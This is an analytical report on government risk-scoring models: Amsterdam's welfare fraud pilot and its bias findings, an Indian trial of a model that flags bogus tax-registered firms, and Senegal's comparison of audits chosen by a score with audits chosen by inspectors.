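| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
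|---|---|---|
| Western | 250 / 200 = 1.25 | 250 / 300 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 250 / 300 = 0.83 | 250 / 200 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating. A feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants is then less likely to raise a score. Amsterdam adjusted the weights this way for Western and non-Western nationality and did not try to correct any other gap.

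On the past applications, the correction made the false positive share almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

Reweighting made other measures worse. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as expected when base rates are unequal. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found it later by sending the city tests to run on the real data, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing.

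Reweighting can also make a model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found this in an experiment with logistic regression, and the effect was strongest in smaller groups. In Amsterdam, the group at risk would be non-Western applicants. Applicants whose errors are missed avoid an investigation, but they can end up with a debt later, which the city wanted to prevent.

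Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in a letter to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The city could test more combinations of characteristics, but each group would contain fewer people, making bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

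In 2023 the city began using the reweighted model on incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city's own accounts give April as the start. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, according to the city's final evaluation, as reported in Çapkurt's legal study of risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025). The city told applicants about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did.

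When the model flagged an application, an employee worked through a checklist of six questions, such as whether the three most important data points clearly suggested a problem, and then decided whether to pass the application to an investigator. Unflagged applications went to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register.

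The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was meant to reduce investigations but increased them. Lighthouse Reports also found that the chance of finding an application worth investigating had barely changed from what it was under the manual process.

The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to an account on openresearch.amsterdam, which documents the city's projects, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt also reports that the city found the model more effective than manual screening.

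The model seems unlikely to have wrongly flagged fewer applications than caseworkers would have. At the manual rate of about 7%, caseworkers would have flagged around 110 of the 1,582 applications, perhaps 60 of them wrongly. The model flagged 408, so more than 85% of its flags would have had to be correct for it to make fewer than 60 mistakes. The city may have meant that a smaller share of flags were wrong, or it may have counted only the cases that remained after staff had used the checklist.

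### Why the model flagged so many people

More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but the manual process flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those cases will therefore flag far too many of the people screened by the manual process.

Suppose it always flags 70% of the applications that are worth investigating and 20% of the others. These are round numbers for illustration, not Smart Check's measured error rates. For every 1,000 applications, the results depend on the base rate as follows:

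| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 100 | 450 | 78% |
| 15% | 105 | 170 | 275 | 38% |
| 7% | 49 | 186 | 235 | 21% |
| 3% | 21 | 194 | 215 | 10% |

At a base rate of 50%, fewer than a quarter of the flags are wrong. At 7%, nearly four-fifths are.

But 7% is the share of applicants whom caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many applications deserved investigation. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of the cases they received, which suggests that the manual process found problems in about 3% of applications, and it must have missed others. If nearly half of the model's 408 flags were justified, about 12% of all applications in the pilot were worth investigating, which is more than caseworkers used to flag. To estimate the true rate, the city would also have needed to check a random sample of the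 unflagged applications.

The cut-off of 0.56 had the same problem. In a population where half of the cases are worth investigating, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance. To convert it to a population with a lower base rate, one multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

0.56 / 0.44 × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096

If the true base rate was 7%, the city was investigating people whose odds of having a problem were 0.096, a probability of about 9%, and it would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93 to reach even odds.

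Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the failure easy to fix by raising the cut-off. That would have produced fewer flags, but the model would have missed more errors. The city would also have had to repeat its bias tests, because two groups with equal false positive shares at one cut-off can have unequal shares at another.

The city could have found the problem earlier with the consequence-free test, by scoring every incoming application for a month and counting the flags. A flag rate of 26%, compared with 7% for caseworkers, would have been a warning before any outcomes were known. The published figures for the original model describe a group in which about half of the people were worth investigating, which is much more like the training data than the ordinary stream of applications.

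### Could the reversal be chance?

The city can check this from its own records, but the pilot's published results do not include the number of wrong flags in each group. As a rough estimate, if half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% excess means that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The shares wrongly flagged are then 14.2% and 11.6%, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to 5.8 points for the difference. The gap between men and women could therefore be due to chance. It would be statistically significant only if about four-fifths or more of the flags were wrong.

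For nationality, the reweighted model had almost no gap on past applications, so random variation in the pilot would have produced a gap in one direction or the other. If 28% of applicants were non-Dutch, as estimated above, a model that treated both groups equally would still show a gap of up to 3.7 points in 19 out of 20 pilots of this size, compared with an original bias of only 4.0 points. Lighthouse Reports describes the excess for Dutch applicants in the pilot as substantial, and a gap well above 3.7 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

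Lighthouse Reports divided the applicants in eight ways, including by three age limits and two definitions of parenthood. With that many comparisons, one or two large gaps can appear by chance even if the model treats everyone alike.

If the reversal was real, the reweighting may have gone too far. The city had chosen the weights to suit its past investigations, and the mix of people applying in 2023 was different.

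In the pilot, as in the old manual process, women and Dutch nationals were more often wrongly flagged. The staff who judged the flags may also have caused this pattern. If they cleared these applicants more readily, both methods would show it even if the model itself was not biased. The checklist may have added to the problem, because employees saw the main factors behind each flag before deciding whether it was right. The city trained them not to rely too heavily on the model, but their judgements were not independent of it.

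### The cost of having no comparison group

During the pilot, Smart Check took over the first screening of all incoming applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, this meant that the city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, but the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications at the same time. The official workflow probably explains the discrepancy. Employees did review applications, but they saw the model's flag first, so no one screened the applications independently for comparison.

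The city could then compare the pilot only with earlier years, and two of its three aims depended on that comparison. If the summer's applications contained more errors than usual, the model would look better than caseworkers even if it wasn't. If more Dutch women than usual sent in confusing but honest forms, the model would look biased in a way caseworkers had not been, although caseworkers might have made the same mistakes on those forms. The lack of a same-period comparison with caseworkers is one reason the city and Lighthouse Reports could reach such different conclusions about the pilot.

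With little extra work, caseworkers could have screened the 1,582 applications without seeing the scores, and investigators could have examined every application that either method flagged. At the usual rate, this would have added at most about 110 cases, and fewer if the two methods often flagged the same applications. Or the city could have randomly assigned each application to one of the two methods. Either design would have shown whether caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals among that summer's applicants.

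An independent screening would also have helped the council with the decision that followed. Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The council needed to know which method treated people better, but it could not learn this from the pilot.

### What staff, critics and welfare recipients concluded

The strongest opposition came early, from the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to features such as year of birth. The developers removed age and several other variables but continued the project. Anke van der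 Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told the journalists that the group had distrusted the model from the start.

Henk Kroon, who helps people with claims at a welfare recipients' union, feared that officials would hide behind the system and that mistakes would become harder to correct. The bias analysis and accuracy figures don't address this concern. To test it, the city would have had to record how long wrongly flagged people waited for their money and whether they got errors corrected.

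In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project. He thought the model would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The pilot supports his point about usefulness well, since it did not lead to fewer investigations or clearly improve precision.

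Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the project could still succeed and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. But he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason, and the city council agreed the following April.

Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. Caseworkers could not meet a requirement of certainty either. It would have been better to set the largest acceptable gap before the pilot, for instance by requiring that the model's false positive shares differ between groups by no more than the caseworkers' do. With fewer than 1,600 applications, the result might still have been unclear, but the city would have known what a longer pilot had to establish.

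Even a clear result on that measure would not have shown whether the model was discriminatory. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that fairness measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. Whether a model discriminates also depends on what happens to the people it selects and whether they can challenge a wrong decision. Weerts adds, in an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. That is a good reason to test a model first where its flags have no consequences, as Amsterdam did, and to make the test as close to live use as possible.

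The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach. Harry Bodaar, the adviser who had supplied the figures on fruitless investigations, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

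Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found the decision unsatisfying because the caseworkers' process has biases of its own. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

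## An Indian tax department: finding firms that exist only on paper

A tax department in India inspected a random selection of the firms a model had flagged, so it had the comparison group that Amsterdam's live pilot lacked. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* that the model was good at identifying firms that did not exist. But inspecting the flagged firms did not significantly increase the number of registrations the department cancelled or the tax it recovered.

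The researchers' abstract gives the trial's location only as "an Indian state". It was probably Punjab. *Improving State Taxation Capacity using Administrative Data*, a project page from the tax research centre ICTD, describes the team's plan to build the tool with tax authorities there, but the team also had plans for Tamil Nadu. The researchers had first developed their method on tax returns from Delhi and tested it there in simulations.

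### How a bogus firm cuts another firm's tax

Under a value added tax, a firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) gives the example of a copper firm that sells $60 of metal to a circuit maker. The circuit maker sells its product for $80 to a smartphone maker, which charges consumers $90.

Both the buyer and the seller report each sale. The buyer gains from reporting a high price and the seller from reporting a low one, which makes it harder for them to agree on a lie. A bogus firm, which is registered and files returns but has no real business, gets around this. It gives the copper firm a receipt for $41 of supplies that never existed and reports the same sale, so the two returns match.

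| Firm | Taxable amount, honest returns | Taxable amount, with the false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Copper firm | $60 | $60 − $41 = $19 |
| Bogus firm | – | $41 − $40 = $1 |
| Circuit maker | $80 − $60 = $20 | $20 |
| Smartphone maker | $90 − $80 = $10 | $10 |
| Total | $90 | $50 |

The bogus firm owes almost nothing because it claims $40 of purchases on which nobody has paid tax. If the tax rate were 10%, the copper firm would save $4.10 and the bogus firm would owe 10 cents, leaving the two firms $4 to share.

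Media reports put the loss in Delhi alone at about $300 million a year. The problem continued after India switched to a national goods and services tax in 2017. India's Ministry of Finance told parliament that a nationwide drive had detected 29,273 bogus firms, with suspected evasion of about 440 billion rupees.

### Labels only for the firms that were caught

In Delhi, officials in a central office drew up a list of risky firms, using a few signs such as a low ratio of tax to turnover or an invalid address. Local inspectors then visited the firms, and the department cancelled the registration of any that failed the inspection. It kept an organised record only of the cancellations, not of which firms it had inspected or why, so a firm that had passed an inspection looked the same in the data as one that nobody had visited.

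In the training data, therefore, a cancelled firm counted as bogus, but any other firm could be honest or undetected. This makes the selective labels problem harder than it is with restaurant inspections, where a restaurant that passes still has a result on file.

The researchers began by training the model to separate the firms that had been caught from all the others. A model trained this way estimates the product of two probabilities:

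chance of being caught = chance of being bogus × chance that a bogus firm of this kind is caught

If the department catches the same share of every kind of bogus firm, the model's scores are too low but its ranking is unaffected. Otherwise, the model ranks the kinds of firm that inspectors already catch higher than it should. Suppose 10% of scrap dealers and 10% of software firms are bogus, and inspectors catch half of the bogus scrap dealers but only a tenth of the bogus software firms. Then 5% of scrap dealers and 1% of software firms are labelled bogus, and the model scores scrap dealers five times as high though both groups are equally risky.

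To correct this, the department would have to inspect some firms with low and middling scores too, and record the honest ones it finds. More data of the same kind would not help. Mahajan and colleagues proposed spreading inspections across the range of scores, which would also show how common bogus firms are.

### What the simulations showed

The Delhi model was a random forest trained on the returns of about 316,000 firms. It scored each firm's return for each period, then combined that firm's scores, because a firm is either bogus or not, regardless of how a single return looks.

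Some of the model's features described the firm itself, and others described its trading partners. The partners mattered because bogus firms seemed to know what the department looked for. *Who is Bogus?* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2018) found that these firms tended to have a middling ratio of tax to turnover, which suggests they were avoiding the extremes that officials checked.

The researchers first tested the model by cross-validation, training it on some of the firms and scoring the rest. The department had already identified 305 (76%) of the 400 highest-scoring firms as bogus, but only 48 of the next 400.

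They then ran a stricter test, a temporal validation in which they scored the firms still operating at each of six cut-off points. A flag counted as correct if the department later cancelled the firm.

| Cut-off period | Top 400 later cancelled | Precision | All firms later cancelled | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 24% | 416 | 23% |
| 4 | 155 | 39% | 412 | 38% |
| 6 | 156 | 39% | 437 | 36% |
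| 8 | 157 | 39% | 395 | 40% |
| 10 | 46 | 12% | 114 | 40% |
| 12 | 10 | 3% | 22 | 45% |

Precision was at best about half the cross-validation figure. Part of the drop arose because firms cancelled before the cut-off no longer counted as finds, which left fewer to find. But cross-validation also let the model learn from later events, and the researchers warned that features based on trading partners can leak information.

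The very low precision at the last two cut-offs is weak evidence about the model's quality. Recall held up, but few cancellations remained in the data after those dates, so even a perfect list of 400 firms could have contained only 114 correct flags at period 10 and 22 at period 12.

These figures all count a flag as wrong if the firm had never been caught. In the cross-validation test, 95 of the top 400 firms had never been caught. If a third of those were bogus, the true precision was 84%. Inspectors can settle such cases by visiting the firm, so precision can be higher in the field than in a simulation even if the model is no better. The two are therefore hard to compare directly, although Barwahwala and colleagues found their later model accurate in both.

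*Who's bogus?* (2018), the team's conference paper on Delhi, estimated from the simulations that the department could recover US$40 million in revenue. In the best simulated period, the gain was about $108,000 per inspection. Both figures assume that the department stops a bogus firm as soon as the model finds it, and that the firm's customers then pay the tax they had avoided. The simulations used old returns, so they could not test either assumption.

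### Leaving some flagged firms uninspected

In the field trial, the researchers randomly chose some of the suspicious firms to leave uninspected as a control group. Inspectors visited the others.

Accuracy was easier to measure than in Johnson County, because inspecting a firm shows whether it exists without affecting whether it does. The department could therefore measure precision among the firms it visited. A delayed inspection could still leave the result unclear, since an empty office may be the former address of a real business that has closed or moved.

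According to EDI's *Who is Bogus?*, a project page from a research programme on economic institutions, the team originally planned for the Delhi trial to compare the model with the department's own way of finding bogus firms. Withholding inspections instead shows whether visiting the flagged firms achieves anything, but not whether officials would have chosen better or worse targets themselves.

Researchers can also use random withholding to study what happens to a bogus firm's customers. Under the 2019 plan, if a real firm bought false receipts from three suspicious suppliers, chance would decide how many of them inspectors visited. The researchers could then compare similar customers that had lost different numbers of suppliers, to see whether losing suppliers led them to pay more tax or find new sellers. Such switching would complicate the main comparison, because if customers of an inspected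 firm moved to one in the withheld group, the inspection would have shifted the evasion without reducing it.

### Why accurate flags led to so little

Before the state gained any money from a flagged firm in the inspection group, an inspector had to visit the address and report that the firm did not exist, and an official had to cancel its registration. The department then had to trace the customers that had used the firm's receipts, disallow their claims and collect the tax. A flagged firm in the withheld group got no visit as a result of the model, but the department could still catch it through its ordinary checks, if those continued to cover such firms.

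The effect on cancellations is the difference between the two groups, so it can be small whether both groups have few cancellations or both have many. The following figures are invented and assume that each group has 100 flagged firms, 70 of them bogus.

| | Cancelled, inspected group | Cancelled, withheld group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials act on every finding, and ordinary checks catch few | 70 | 10 | +60 |
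| Officials act on few findings | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Ordinary checks catch most of the same firms | 70 | 65 | +5 |

Based on a close study of how the department works, Barwahwala and colleagues attribute their result to selection bias and to institutional obstacles to fitting the model into existing administrative systems. The procedures in Delhi suggest how each could reduce the effect.

**Selection bias** can arise because the model learns from firms the department has already caught. Its highest scores then go to firms the department is good at catching, many of which would lose their registrations anyway. The Delhi simulations show how serious this could be. A flag counted as correct only if the department later cancelled the firm's registration without the model's help. At three of the six cut-offs, 39% of the top 400 firms met that test, so at least that share would eventually have lost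 their registrations even if the department had withheld its new inspections from all 400.

The model could still have been useful by finding those firms sooner. That would have shortened the time they stayed in business, but it would not have changed the number of cancellations counted at the end of a long follow-up.

**Institutional friction** means that a correct flag, or even a failed inspection, does not lead to action. Mahajan and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2018, noting that inspectors need to justify inspecting a firm, but a random forest gives them a score without a simple reason. Officials who already have a list from the central office may also give low priority to a second list from outside researchers.

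Recovering the tax is harder still. A bogus firm probably has few assets to seize, and its customers have the money and can insist that their purchases were real. In a drive from October to December 2023, Indian authorities detected 4,153 bogus firms and suspected evasion of 120 billion rupees. They collected only 3.2 billion rupees, less than 3% of that sum, according to a parliamentary question to India's Ministry of Finance.

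### How much the result rules out

An effect that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. But if most of the inspected firms did not exist, and officials had cancelled them while leaving the withheld firms alone, even a small trial would have detected the effect on cancellations. With just 50 firms in each group, for example, cancellation rates of 70% and 10% would give a 95% interval of about 45 to 75 percentage points for the difference. The result is therefore strong evidence that accurate flags did not lead to extra cancellations on anything like that scale.

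A modest benefit is much harder to rule out. If officials cancelled 15 of 100 inspected firms and 10 of 100 withheld ones, the interval would run from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14.

The tax recovery result is probably weaker evidence, because the amounts vary so much between firms that a few large debts can determine the result. A trial could also easily miss a small but worthwhile effect. For example, if the department collected 2% of the $108,000 per inspection in the best Delhi simulation, it would gain about $2,200 a visit, probably more than the visit cost.

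### The model, the timing or the procedure

The model's flags were accurate on new cases, so it did not fail in the most obvious way. But if selection bias explains much of the result, part of the problem was still the model, because it had learned to find firms that the department could find without it. High precision does not rule out this problem and may even be a sign of it. A more useful model would flag bogus firms that ordinary checks miss, and the department could train one only by inspecting firms it would not normally suspect.

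If friction explains more of it, a better model would change little. EDI asked on its project page whether the bottleneck was locating bogus firms, collecting the tax or corruption. The trial suggests that locating the kind of firm this model finds was not the main bottleneck. It does not show that the department is good at locating other kinds, and a low cancellation rate alone would not show whether officials were overworked or corrupt.

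The department can test these explanations with its own records. A high cancellation rate in both groups would suggest selection bias, while a low rate in both would suggest friction. The dates of each flag, visit, cancellation and last tax return would show whether timing was the problem. If most flagged firms had stopped filing before an inspector arrived, even prompt cancellation would have prevented little further evasion.

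Research from Ecuador suggests that the department could pursue the customers of fake firms instead of the fake firms themselves. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2022), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, studied a campaign that did this and led to substantial tax recovery. The campaign was not a test of a risk model, and Ecuador's tax authority may have stronger powers or better records than an Indian state. But it targeted the firms that had the money, while the Indian department aimed its inspections at firms that existed only on paper.

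Stopping false claims before customers use them may be easier than collecting the tax afterwards. In the Indian drive of late 2023, the authorities protected about 10 billion rupees by blocking tax credits, three times as much as they collected. A model could help with this only if its flags reached officials who can block a credit quickly, without waiting for the firm's registration to be cancelled.

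## Senegal: tax audits chosen by a score and by inspectors

Senegal's tax administration compared audit targets picked by officials with targets picked by a model, which was not possible in the Indian trial. Until 2017 its inspectors chose every firm they audited. From 2018 they chose about half of the firms in the annual programme, and the administration used a risk score to choose the rest.

Audits chosen by inspectors did better than those chosen by the score. The current version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the score had selected it. The score's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. But inspectors decided which cases to open and how long to spend on them, so these figures reflect both the quality of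 the score and the inspectors' response to it.

### A formula instead of a trained model

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe how the score works:

1. Link each firm's returns for value added tax, corporate income tax and payroll tax with records from third parties, such as customs and the state bodies that buy from the firm.
2. Look for discrepancies between these sources. One example is a firm that declares less turnover than its imports and government contracts imply.
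3. Look for anomalies by comparing the firm with others of similar size in the same sector. An unusually low profit margin is one.
4. Give each discrepancy one to ten points according to its size, and each anomaly one point if the firm is in the most extreme tenth of its group.
5. Weight the points, add them up over the past four years, and rank the firms in each tax office.

The final version of the score used four discrepancies and six anomalies. The researchers set the weights by judgement. They gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly, such as a low profit margin, may only mean a bad year or poor management.

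The score did not use machine learning because inspectors needed to understand why a firm was on the list, and because the administration had few digitised results from past audits to train a model on. An early random forest predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators but was much harder to interpret.

The score was based on little data for many firms. Third-party records covered only about 28% of taxpayers, so the rest could score highly mainly through anomalies, which were the weaker kind of evidence.

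### Dividing the audit programme

In a full audit, a team of inspectors visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. In a desk audit, a single inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Inspectors proposed their cases first, without seeing the scores. The researchers then took firms from the top of the ranking, matching the number the inspectors had proposed in most offices, and a committee removed some that inspectors had recently audited.

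Inspectors and the score each selected half of the full audits. For desk audits, Bachas and colleagues give the shares for inspectors, score and random selection as 45%, 45% and 10% in one part of their paper and 40%, 40% and 20% in another. Their counts roughly fit both, because about 20% of desk cases were random in 2018 and 2019 but none were in 2020, which makes 10% over the three years.

The researchers also randomised the information inspectors received about each desk case. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the trial's registration, set out three versions: no extra information, the firm's three main risk indicators, or those indicators plus a spreadsheet of four years of the firm's tax and third-party data. The randomisation covered the cases inspectors chose themselves as well as the others.

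However, the experiment compares the top choices of each method, rather than firms randomly assigned to a method. Only 16 of the 317 full audits in the first year were on both methods' lists. If inspectors had filled the whole programme, they would have had to add lower-priority firms, where there was probably less to find. The comparison may therefore overstate what the administration lost by using the score to fill half of the programme.

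### Cases opened and evasion found

The counts in the 2022 paper show how many of the selected cases inspectors started.

| | Score | Inspectors | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits selected, 2018–2020 | 451 | 533 | – |
| Started | 198 (44%) | 304 (57%) | – |
| Desk audits selected, 2018–2019 | 786 | 693 | 364 |
| Started | 249 (32%) | 346 (50%) | 119 (33%) |
| Desk audits selected, 2020 | 922 | 965 | – |
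| Started | 51 (6%) | 50 (5%) | – |

These counts are rough. For medium-sized taxpayers in 2018, they include more started desk audits than selected ones among the inspectors' own cases.

The next table compares cases selected by the score and cases selected at random with cases chosen by inspectors. The estimates adjust for tax office, line of business and year, and the 95% intervals come from the published standard errors. The last three rows cover only audits that inspectors started.

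| Difference from inspectors' choices | Full audits: score | Desk audits: score | Desk audits: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started, in points | −11.7 (−17 to −6) | −1.6 (−4 to 0) | −1.6 (−7 to 4) |
| Led to a tax adjustment, in points | −3.6 (−11 to 4) | −8.2 (−15 to −1) | −15.0 (−25 to −5) |
| Size of first tax demand | −32% (−52 to −2) | +15% (−15 to 56) | +1% (−31 to 47) |
| Evasion as a share of turnover, in points | +3.4 (−2 to 9) | −2.5 (−6 to 1) | −0.3 (−6 to 6) |

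The gap in started desk audits looks small because the figures include 2020, when inspectors opened hardly any desk cases from either list. In the two earlier years, they opened half of the cases they had chosen themselves and a third of those chosen by the score.

In the 2019 programme, inspectors spent an average of 19 days on each case chosen by the score, compared with 41 on each case they chose themselves. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Brockmeyer, 2024) also reports that the audits chosen by the score were faster and needed fewer staff. The later analysis finds them less cost-effective, so the savings evidently did not make up for the smaller amounts they uncovered.

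One argument for a score is that it stops inspectors from picking firms they can extract bribes from, or sparing firms that have paid. The researchers surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited, and found that the score made no difference to corruption. This is not surprising, because the score changed which firms inspectors dealt with but not the inspectors, their pay or their power over a firm once an audit began. Firms may also hesitate to report bribes in a survey. According to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, firms rated audits chosen by the score less favourably than those chosen by inspectors.

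### Why the published figures differ

The experiment's main results have changed a great deal between versions.

| Version | Audits carried out | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 working paper | 4 points fewer | Similar amounts in started audits |
| April 2024 abstract | Fewer | Similar amounts |
| September 2025 working paper, original abstract | 18 points fewer | 89% less |
| Same paper, current abstract | 17 points fewer | 47% less |

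The last row has the latest figures, which also appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) and in the World Bank's listing of the paper as of May 2026. The Centre for Economic Policy Research edition still has the older figures.

The gap rises from 4 points to 17 or 18 largely because the figures cover different audits. The 4-point figure pools full and desk audits, whereas the International Growth Centre describes the 18 points as the gap for full audits alone. The gap for full audits was already about 12 points in the 2022 paper. The rest of the rise may come from that paper's incomplete outcome data, which the researchers planned to replace with records digitised by hand. The amounts are also more consistent than they look. In the 2022 paper, the first tax demand in a full audit was 32% smaller for cases chosen by the score,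 and the interval around that estimate includes 47%.

The change from 89% to 47% probably corrects a wording mistake. The abstract of the September 2025 working paper seems to have turned "89% more" into "89% less". If audits chosen by the score detect 47% less than audits chosen by inspectors, they find 53 francs for every 100 that the inspectors' choices find. The inspectors' choices then detect 100/53, or 1.89, times as much, which is 89% more. If this explanation is right, the estimate hardly changed, though the move from 18 to 17 points suggests there was also a small revision to the data or method.

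In a World Bank check of the code for *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. This shows that the code produces the published results from the researchers' data, but the check could not show whether inspectors had recorded their audits fully.

### What an unopened audit hides

Leaving a selected case unopened is an override, a staff decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Nobody then learns whether the firm was evading tax, so the selective labels problem occurs after selection as well as before it.

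Inspectors started 44% of the full audits selected by the score, and roughly two-thirds of those led to an adjustment, so they found evasion in about 29% of all the firms it selected. The score's precision, meaning the share of selected firms that were evading tax, could therefore be anywhere from about 29%, if none of the firms not audited were evading, to about 85%, if all of them were. The range for the inspectors' list is about 40% to 83%, so these results alone cannot show which list contained more evaders.

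Looking only at the audits inspectors started narrows the range, but it assumes that these cases resemble the ones they didn't start. The two groups differed because inspectors preferred the larger firms on the list.

The meaning of the 47% shortfall also depends on whether unopened audits are counted as finding nothing. Suppose inspectors start 57% of their own cases and 40% of those chosen by the score. If unopened audits count as zero, the score's list will yield 30% less even if each started audit finds the same amount. For the shortfall to reach 47%, the score's started audits would also have to find about 24% less on average. If the 47% covers only audits that took place, all of it is a difference in what those audits found.

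Counting unopened audits as zero is right when deciding whether to adopt this score with these inspectors, just as Johnson County counted people its outreach team never reached. But that method should not be used to measure how well the score identifies evaders.

### Separating firm size, weak selection and low effort

Inspectors chose much larger firms than those chosen by score. In the 2019 programme, the firms inspectors chose had declared an average yearly turnover of 463 million CFA francs, compared with 290 million for those chosen by score. Inspectors almost never chose a firm declaring less than 16 million, whereas a very low declaration could count as a sign of risk in the score.

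If firms on both lists hid the same share of their turnover, this difference in size alone would make the score's audits detect 37% less evasion. Size could therefore explain much of the gap. The score would then be about as good as inspectors at finding evaders, but the evaders it found would be smaller. This is still a drawback for a tax office that wants revenue. The office could partly correct it by ranking firms by how much they are likely to owe instead of how irregular their returns look.

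Firm size does not explain the unopened audits. Bachas and colleagues found that, at almost every level of turnover, inspectors were less likely to start audits selected by the score than those selected by inspectors. Brockmeyer likewise reports that observable differences between the firms cannot account for the gap.

The availability of third-party data explains more. For firms without it, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start a full audit when the score had chosen the case than when they had chosen it themselves, and the score-selected audits they did start were 11 points less likely to end in an adjustment. For firms with it, inspectors were only about 1 point less likely to start the score's cases, and those cases were 10 points more likely to end in an adjustment. The researchers had included the question of whether the best selection method depends on such data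 in the trial's registration, so they did not come up with it after seeing the results. The finding suggests that inspectors were willing to take a case from the score when the records gave them solid information to pursue.

The information experiment tested a simpler obstacle, that inspectors lacked time to gather the data behind a flag. Giving them this data raised the share of desk audits they started by 3.5 percentage points. It had no clear effect on whether an audit led to an adjustment (0.4 percentage points, standard error 3.4) or on how much evasion the audit found, so easier access to the same data was evidently not enough to improve audit results.

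### What the random desk audits add

Inspectors could tell which desk cases they had chosen themselves, but the spreadsheet labelled both the cases chosen by the score and those chosen at random "New methods". The administration also assigned both kinds at random among the inspectors in an office. Comparing the score's cases with the random ones therefore shows how good the score was, with much less interference from inspectors' attitudes to cases they had not chosen.

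In 2018 and 2019, inspectors started 32% of the desk audits selected by the score and 33% of those selected at random. Among the audits they started, those selected by the score were about 7 percentage points more likely to lead to an adjustment. Inspectors started only 119 of the random audits, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The score may have been moderately better than random selection, but the trial does not establish this.

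The starting rates may have been equal because inspectors treated every outside case alike, without looking closely enough to notice the riskier firms. Or inspectors may have looked closely and found the firms with high scores no more promising than firms chosen at random.

### Would machine learning have done better?

The researchers used random forests to estimate how well a trained model would have done, according to the *README* (2025) for their code. Even a trained model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This fits the early test, in which a random forest had no clear advantage over the simple indicators.

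Larger gains may be possible elsewhere. The International Growth Centre cites research from Italy in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by a trained model raised detected evasion by 38%. Italy probably has fuller records on its firms than Senegal does.

The Senegalese estimate also depends on what inspectors recorded. If an inspector spent little time on a case and found nothing, a model's training data would count the firm as honest. If inspectors neglected outside cases, a trained model would therefore look less useful than it could be. Random audits would not solve the problem if inspectors neglected those too.

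### Expertise or neglect

Bachas and colleagues think their results reflect inspectors' expertise, the complexity of audits and the limits of the data. An inspector may know from experience which kinds of business underreport, or may have heard about a particular owner. None of this appears in a tax return.

Early data support the idea that inspectors used information that was not in the score. In slides from EDI (2018), the average risk score was 95 for desk cases chosen by the score, 33 for inspectors' choices and 25 for random cases. The inspectors' choices scored only slightly higher than the random cases, but auditing them led to an adjustment 15 percentage points more often.

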